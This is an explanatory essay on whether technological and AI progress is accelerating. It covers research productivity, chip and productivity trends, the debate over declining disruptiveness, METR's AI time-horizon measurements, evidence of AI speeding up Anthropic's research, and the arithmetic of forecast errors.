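A decline in research productivity in one field proves little by itself, because researchers can move to a newer field with easier problems. Figures for the whole economy include those newer fields and still show a decline, but they rely on price statistics, which account poorly for new products. Measures of chip density and crop yields don't depend on prices. Because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, together they make a strong case that a given percentage gain now takes more research.

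Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of a constant percentage gain per researcher as the benchmark. The objection is serious for chips, where density rose more than a millionfold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher added over 50,000 times as many transistors as before. Ideas became far easier to find in absolute terms, even though they got harder to find in percentage terms. The objection matters less for the economy as a whole, where productivity has risen only a few-fold since the 1930s and the gain per researcher has fallen in both percentage and absolute terms.

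### Steady growth from falling productivity

Moore's law held for decades because the number of researchers grew as fast as their productivity fell. Suppose that every 1 per cent improvement in a technology lowers research productivity by β per cent. If the technology improves at rate g, research productivity falls at rate βg. Growth stays constant when the number of researchers grows at the same rate, n, so

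g = n / β

For chips, n is about 6.8 per cent and g is 35 per cent, which makes β about 0.19. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each further improvement would slow the next one, and after t years the growth rate would be

g(t) = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t)

The table compares the two cases, starting with one unit of researchers and one unit of density.

| Year | Researchers, if growing | Density, if researchers grow | Density, if researchers stay constant | Growth rate, if researchers stay constant |
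|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 33 | 14 | 21% |
| 20 | 3.9 | 1,100 | 83 | 15% |
| 40 | 15 | 1.2 million | 860 | 9% |

After forty years with a constant number of researchers, chip density would still be rising, but it would be doubling every seven years instead of every two. This calculation assumes that past progress makes research harder. If research instead gets 6.8 per cent harder every year regardless of progress, density would level off at about 170 times its starting value.

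These results count against Kurzweil's claim that better tools help people make still better ones faster. Chip designers in 2014 had far more powerful computers than those in 1971, yet each achieved only an eighteenth of the percentage gain that a designer had in 1971. The tools surely helped, and productivity would probably have fallen further without them, but they did not offset the growing difficulty of the work. In the feedback equation dW/dt = cW^p, a fixed number of chip researchers would give a p of about 0.8, just below the 1 that Kurzweil needs for exponential growth.

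### American productivity since 1920

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the most important inventions are behind us. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimates that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, but only 0.6 per cent a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.0 per cent a year in the decade to 2004, as companies adopted computers and the internet, then slowed to 0.4 per cent in the decade to 2014.

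Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that many of the great changes could happen only once. Between 1870 and 1940, American city homes gained electricity, gas, running water, sewers and telephones. Engineers could improve these networks later, but households with running water had already stopped carrying it. He argues that computers changed communication and entertainment enormously but had less effect on food, clothing, housing and transport.

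Statisticians miss much of what people gain from new technology, because a free map or encyclopedia adds almost nothing to measured output. But this explains a slowdown only if the statistics have become worse, and they also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics and indoor plumbing. The economist Chad Syverson (2017) calculated in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* that Americans would have produced about 3 trillion dollars more in 2015 without the slowdown after 2004. Most estimates of the value of free internet services are far smaller.

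A better reply is that general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy, take decades to produce their largest gains. The historian Paul David argued this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that ran through the building. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had built factories where each machine had its own motor.

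By that analogy, slow growth today could be the start of a boom. The argument is plausible for a new technology, but it is hard to disprove because anyone can say the boom hasn't arrived yet. Computers have already produced one boom, which lasted about ten years.

Gordon expected output per hour to grow by 1.2 per cent a year between 2015 and 2040. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose by more than 2 per cent in 2024. That counts against his forecast, but productivity growth varies so much from year to year that even several years of faster growth could be temporary.

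### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that might appear before an economic singularity, which he defines as a boundary after which growth increases sharply as improvements in computing spread through the economy.

Whether this happens depends on how easily computers can replace workers. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson describes a simulation in which the number of workers stays constant and technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year. The elasticity of substitution is 1.25, which means that when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital, companies use about 1.25 per cent more capital per worker. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital earns a growing share of income. Output depends more and more on capital, the input that improves fastest, so output accelerates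 even though technology improves at a constant rate.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with American data.

| Indicator | Sign of an approaching singularity | Actual trend |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 per cent | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | Falling slowly |
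| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slightly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100 per cent | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Only capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital moved in the predicted direction. At their current pace, both would take about a century to become dominant. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

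The tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an acceleration by the 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because the model assumes that machines replace workers gradually and at a fixed elasticity. If a new kind of machine could suddenly do many more jobs, past trends would be little help in predicting it.

### Inventions per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner claimed that innovation had peaked in the nineteenth century. He took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. The bell-shaped curve he fitted to the result peaked in 1873. He concluded that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

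Without the division by population, Huebner's own formula implies about 21 important events a year in 1873 and about 36 in 2000. The yearly number rose by roughly 70 per cent, while the population more than quadrupled. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators were becoming a smaller share of the world's people. Their share would fall if population grew fastest in poor countries with few laboratories, even if innovators everywhere were as productive as ever.

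The supposed limit comes from fitting a bell curve, which always produces one because the area under the curve is finite. Huebner assumed that innovation per head would rise exponentially if there were no limit, but it could instead fall slowly forever as ideas got harder to find.

Huebner also counted patents granted to American residents per head of the American population, to avoid the problem of poor countries. This rate peaked in 1916. Reason (2005) reported that it had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. The recovery fits a bell curve poorly, and it may reflect changes in patenting as much as changes in invention. Sanders (1962) had judged in *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity* that no existing measure, including patents, was satisfactory even as a crude guide to inventiveness.

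John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's count but thought it missed where progress now takes place. In Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprinted news article, he says that innovation increasingly happens "under the hood", such as in the computing used to design and build a car. Huebner answered that an advance too small for historians of technology to notice is probably minor. A list of famous inventions does miss thousands of small improvements. But if those improvements were accelerating, they should eventually show up in cost, performance or output, and Smart doesn't identify a measure in which they do.

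In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that historians should study the technologies people use instead of judging technology by its inventions. For example, the German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses, and corrugated iron probably matters more to the world's poor cities than many celebrated inventions do. A timeline of inventions dates a technology decades before most people have it and omits old technologies that are still spreading.

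In *Moore's Curse* (2015), Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and materials, complains that the rapid improvement of chips has given people false expectations about other technologies. Steam turbines have become only about 1.5 per cent more efficient a year, and corn yields have risen by about 2 per cent a year. He also stresses how much modern life depends on steel, cement and synthetic fertilizer, which chemists learned to make on an industrial scale before the First World War. Edgerton and Smil weaken the case for a general acceleration, but they also weaken Huebner's argument, because old inventions can spread rapidly even when few new ones appear.

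### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that new research breaks with earlier work less often than it used to. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the CD index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of its predecessors or together with them. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

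CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If six later papers cite only the new work, two cite both the new work and its references, and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that the new work has completely displaced its predecessors in later citations, and −1 means that every later paper cites them together. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score of papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

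A paper with a low score can still be important. In the study, the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, and a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham on calculating the behaviour of electrons scores −0.22. Both contributed to Nobel prizes.

The dispute is about papers that appear in the database without references. B and R are zero for these papers, so a single later citation gives them the highest possible score, 1. Suppose they all score 1 and every other paper scores 0. If 20 per cent of records lack references, the average is 0.20. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 2 per cent, the average falls to 0.02, a 90 per cent drop in measured disruption without any change in the science.

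Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that errors in the data largely explain the reported decline. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 from the original charts, although they remained in the averages. Removing them almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents. Holst and his colleagues also looked up 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some.

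*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) raises a separate problem. Reference lists have become several times longer over the past half-century, which gives later papers more chances to cite a predecessor and lowers the index. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the preprint of their study, Park's team had anticipated part of this objection by adjusting the index for the growing number of citations to earlier work.

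Park and his co-authors answered Holst in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They controlled for missing references, as their critics had proposed, and still found a small but statistically significant decline. A paper from 1969 scores about 0.013 lower than a comparable one from 1945, whereas missing references raise a score by 0.69. They point out that the whole remaining decline is as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That could mean the decline is important, but it could equally mean that the index barely distinguishes Nobel-winning work from the average.

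Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied to the critique in *Nature* in August 2026. By then the critique had a milder title, in which dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that his team had refuted the critique. The milder title suggests that the critics no longer attribute the whole decline to bad data, but their correction still removes most of the steep fall in the original charts for papers.

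*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the authors, and many of the studies use the same databases and similar indices, so they amount to far fewer than 105 independent confirmations. The most useful studies don't use citations. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. There are exceptions to the decline, including AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014.

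Even if the average disruptiveness of papers has really fallen, breakthroughs may not be getting rarer. A study of 41 million papers found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year. If that is right, scientists are still producing breakthroughs at a steady pace but publishing many more papers for each one.

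### How long can research effort keep growing?

Bloom's results are the strongest of this evidence. They refute the idea that progress accelerates automatically because each generation of researchers has better tools, but they are compatible with continued exponential growth as long as someone keeps paying for more research. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues on similar grounds that growth need not stagnate when ideas get harder to find. Over the long run this must be right, since growth sped up during the industrial revolution even though people had presumably already found many of the easiest ideas.

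But the number of human researchers can't outgrow the population for ever, just as spending on computers can't outgrow the economy for ever. If researchers make up 1 per cent of a constant workforce and their number grows by 4.3 per cent a year, roughly the American rate since the 1930s, they will make up all of it after 107 years. Countries such as China and India can train many more scientists, which could postpone the slowdown for decades. After that, continued exponential growth would require either a lasting rise in research productivity or non-human researchers, such as AI agents.

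## What measurements of AI progress show

AI companies already use their own models as research assistants, so AI is a direct test of whether a technology can speed up its own progress. The most widely quoted measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes these measurements, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers them the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

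### How METR builds a time horizon

In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and other METR researchers proposed measuring a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the group publishes new results, describes the procedure:

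1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools for working on a computer, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

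The logistic curve here describes success on shorter and longer tasks, so it has nothing to do with progress levelling off over time. If t is the length of a task and H the horizon, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

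A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most practical purposes. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Putting these two figures into the formula gives a k of about 0.8 and a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

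The choice of success rate affects the trend much less. As long as k stays the same, the 80 per cent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 per cent horizon, so both double in the same time. METR has found very similar trends for the two.

### A doubling time that depends on the window

Kwa's team found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with 228 tasks instead of 170.

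| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. Later windows have shorter doubling times, which is consistent with accelerating progress, but the choice of tasks also had a large effect. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks (four doublings) and 59 times on the new ones (almost six). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

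*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the statistician Fithian, gives another reason for caution. METR assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Fithian dropped that assumption, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

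Models crossed this easy stretch in 2024. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 57 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months, it rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 110 days. Two comparisons are limited evidence, but they suggest that some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 came from the scale.

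The doubling time has not kept shrinking since then. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its recent time horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent. That is at most a third of a doubling, so it hardly changes the trend. Later estimates of the doubling time are near four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives that figure for METR's plot.

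The tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the latest models well. In January METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on just five of them. A month later, METR (2026) reported that models had nearly saturated even the enlarged set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no progress since Opus 4.5 came out two and a half months earlier, while the high end would mean the horizon had doubled about every three weeks. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

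Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the trend. If METR had overestimated every task's length by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the doubling time would be unchanged. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error in the same direction on every task, as large as the differences between individual testers, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

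### Acceleration or a single break?

METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity would remain even if a ceiling were close, as it did for Modis's forecasts. The data used to compare the exponential with the hyperbola also end only about a year after the possible speed-up began, so they provide little evidence about acceleration since then.

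*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, used an accelerating curve. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, the curve gave an 80 per cent horizon of four hours for the end of 2025, and GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, according to the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. This gives the curve little support, because steady growth from GPT-5's level, with a doubling time of 89 days, would have reached four hours by about May 2026, and a difference of a few months is too small to distinguish the two curves.

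The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the highest score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and that the rate has since stayed at about 14 to 16 points a year.

This index rises in a straight line while METR's horizon rises exponentially, yet both can describe the same progress, just as Elo ratings and odds do in chess. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five more points on the index go with one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. If E is the index and H the horizon, then

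H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

Adding 15 points doubles the horizon three times, making it eight times as long. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months, compared with every seven and a half months at the earlier pace of roughly 8 points a year. Both doubling times are close to METR's, but they don't independently confirm METR's figures because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already tested.

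A single break in 2024, followed by a new steady rate, therefore explains the results for public models at least as well as continuous acceleration. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a century of computing data. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, may have caused the break. Newsroom America credits this method with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and notes that it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

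Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that current measures cannot show whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. He says this requires a scale on which each step always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer, and he thinks no measure of AI capability provides one. Fithian's result supports him, because it shows that even equal multiples of human working time are not equal steps for AI. But a forecaster who only wants to know when AI will be able to do a week-long programming task does not need such a scale. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans is enough, provided that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

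### Test tasks and real work

METR warns that its test results often don't carry over to real work. Its human testers and AI agents start with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, while people in real jobs know the project and their colleagues. Real work also tends to involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. A time horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that AI can do an employee's daily work.

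Data from inside the companies suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed on tasks of different lengths in their own research. According to Naam, the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Based on Epoch's index and METR's tests, one would expect horizons 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

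Part of this gap arises because METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster. Even if experts were always ten times faster, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

This is the best public evidence against reading METR's horizons literally, but it is weaker evidence about the rate of progress. Four months is a short period, and as a model improves, researchers probably give it harder work of the same length, which would hold down its success rate. The companies also collected the data themselves.

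In its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR extended the tests in the direction critics had asked for. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so the models' failure to design useful evaluations bears directly on whether AI can take over its own development.

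### What feedback would look like

The claim that AI speeds up AI research applies Kurzweil's argument about better tools to a tool that can do some of the thinking. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI designs its successor without human help.

A faster pace does not by itself show that the feedback will run away. If AI makes research twice as fast and then stops adding to the speed, progress continues at a higher constant rate. If AI keeps adding to the speed, the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is, as in Kurzweil's model.

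Suppose AI research already moves twice as fast as it used to, and doubling its speed again requires progress that used to take two years. At the current pace, that progress takes 12 months. The table shows three possibilities for later doublings, assuming for simplicity that the speed changes in steps.

| Progress needed for each further doubling of speed | Next doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
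| The same each time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice as much each time | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Four times as much each time | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

All three rows start from the same observation, a pace that has doubled once. The first row is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after two years. In the third, progress still speeds up, but ever more slowly. Small changes in acceleration can make dramatic differences to dates, as thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on forecasters' reactions to the latest evidence.

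### What the companies report

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. By the company's count, Claude led 26 per cent of that work in August 2026, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

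The share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share also cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the last tasks left to people may be the hardest to hand over. The index does not measure speed, and Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making the whole much faster if people still had to do the slowest part.

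Anthropic's employees report even larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. The polls are also compatible with a much smaller overall effect. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go only about twice as fast.

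In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. Its estimates of that pace rose that autumn, from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the Claude Opus 5.5 technical report to 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 report.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The most important outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

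The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

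METR's team thought AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, about 80 per cent, though this estimate was very uncertain. They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Staff told them that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully independent contributions. The team saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but they were not confident in that conclusion and had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the study.

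Some of the evidence also fits a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that anyone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single step at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data well. That would still be acceleration, but less of it. There are too few models since the jump to tell whether growth is now 1.6 or 1.9 times the earlier rate.

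METR also concedes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. That could explain why Anthropic's index has sped up while Epoch's, which follows the best public model from any company, has kept a steady pace since 2024. The other possible explanation is that the fastest progress is in models the public has not yet seen.

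Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because companies also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If spending is the main cause, progress will slow when budgets stop growing so fast, as in Kurzweil's model. Progress could keep accelerating even then if AI is the main cause.

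Outsiders cannot check which explanation METR's evidence favours, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His agreement adds little independent support, because he was looking at the same data as METR.

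METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, so critics question how well it can act as a check on them, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR did disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the assessment, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said that the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

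## How far off an exponential forecast can be

Estimates of how fast METR's time horizon doubles range from about four months to about seven. Over 24 months, a doubling time of four months multiplies the horizon by 64, and one of seven months by only 11. A forecaster who uses the slower rate when the faster one is right will predict a level almost six times too low. The error is smaller when measured in time, because the forecaster expects the 64-fold increase after 42 months instead of 24.

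### Errors in the level and errors in the date

If a technology is at level L, has to reach level K and doubles every T months, the wait is

wait = T × log₂(K / L)

An error in the doubling time, T, changes the wait proportionally, while an error in the required level, K, only adds or removes a few doublings. If the required level is 1,000 times today's and the doubling time is four months, the wait is about 40 months. If the required level is actually 10,000 times today's, the wait rises to about 53 months. If the required level is still 1,000 times today's but the doubling time is actually seven months, the wait rises to about 70 months.

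If a forecast underestimates the performance a technology needs by a factor of ten, the technology will reach that level 3.3 doublings later than predicted. That delay is 13 months if performance doubles every four months and just under seven years if it doubles every two years, so the same error matters less when a technology improves faster.

### The computing power of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil both used this arithmetic to forecast human-level AI. They estimated how many calculations the brain performs each second, then extended the trend in computing to see when a machine would match it. Moravec scaled up from the retina, because engineers could write programs that did a similar job to it. In 1988 he put the whole brain at ten trillion calculations a second, and ten years later at 100 trillion. Kurzweil estimated 20 million billion, 200 times Moravec's later figure.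 If computing power doubles every year, as Kurzweil reported in 2001, that difference moves the forecast date by less than eight years.

Kurzweil expected a computer costing about 6,000 dollars to reach his figure of roughly 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2019. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than 10,000 dollars and performed 11 trillion calculations a second, which was too slow by a factor of about 1,800. At one doubling every 16 months, the pace implied by Kurzweil's later figures, closing that gap would take about 14 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since graphics cards offered more calculations per dollar. But the forecast covered only hardware, so its error came from the growth rate and not from uncertainty about the brain.

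The arithmetic also holds only if the trend continues. If the machine needed ten times as much computing power as a forecaster thought, and computing power levelled off at five times that estimate, the machine would never be built.

Computing speed may also be the wrong thing to measure. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 100 trillion in 2005, and none of them could hold a conversation, because nobody had the software. Ajeya Cotra tried to deal with this in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she started from the brain's computing power, then estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of that size and adjusted for future improvements in algorithms.

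For this she had to compare existing algorithms with the brain. She judged them about 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on how other machines compare with their biological counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. They are therefore weak evidence of how far machine learning had advanced by 2020.

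The threshold mattered less than the growth rate. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which most forecasters now consider too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using only her most plausible estimate of the threshold would hardly have changed the date. But her figures implied that effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Later estimates put its growth at 10.7-fold a year. The table shows how this difference affects a wait about as long as the one she had to consider, assuming constant growth.

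| Increase needed | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion-fold | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| 10 trillion-fold | 23.4 years | 12.6 years |

Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that they improved by about 30 per cent a year, but the later estimate is 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 per cent a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a much broader task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than any other. The growth rate was clearly wrong, but nobody can check her forecast date yet because the kind of AI she meant hasn't arrived.

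Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, criticized the model for using single values instead of ranges for such rates. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. A better forecast would have needed a measure of how often trends like these go wrong.

### Testing forecasts on the past

Farmer and Lafond worked out such a measure for the cost of technologies. If y is the logarithm of the cost in year t, their basic model is

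y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n is a random shock. Adding the shocks to Moore's law makes it a random walk with drift, in which every shock has a lasting effect. After floods in Thailand raised the price of hard disks, for example, a random-walk forecast would start from the higher price, whereas a forecast from a fitted trend line would have the price return to the line.

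Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies, mostly chemicals but also energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Like Nagy and colleagues, they tested forecasts on past data. They extended the average change in cost over five years up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

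Suppose the forecaster uses m past yearly changes to look h years ahead, and K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The expected squared error is then

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true drift. The h²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, and it is the larger term once h exceeds m. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate. The table gives the square root of the result, which is the typical error in multiples of one yearly shock.

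| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
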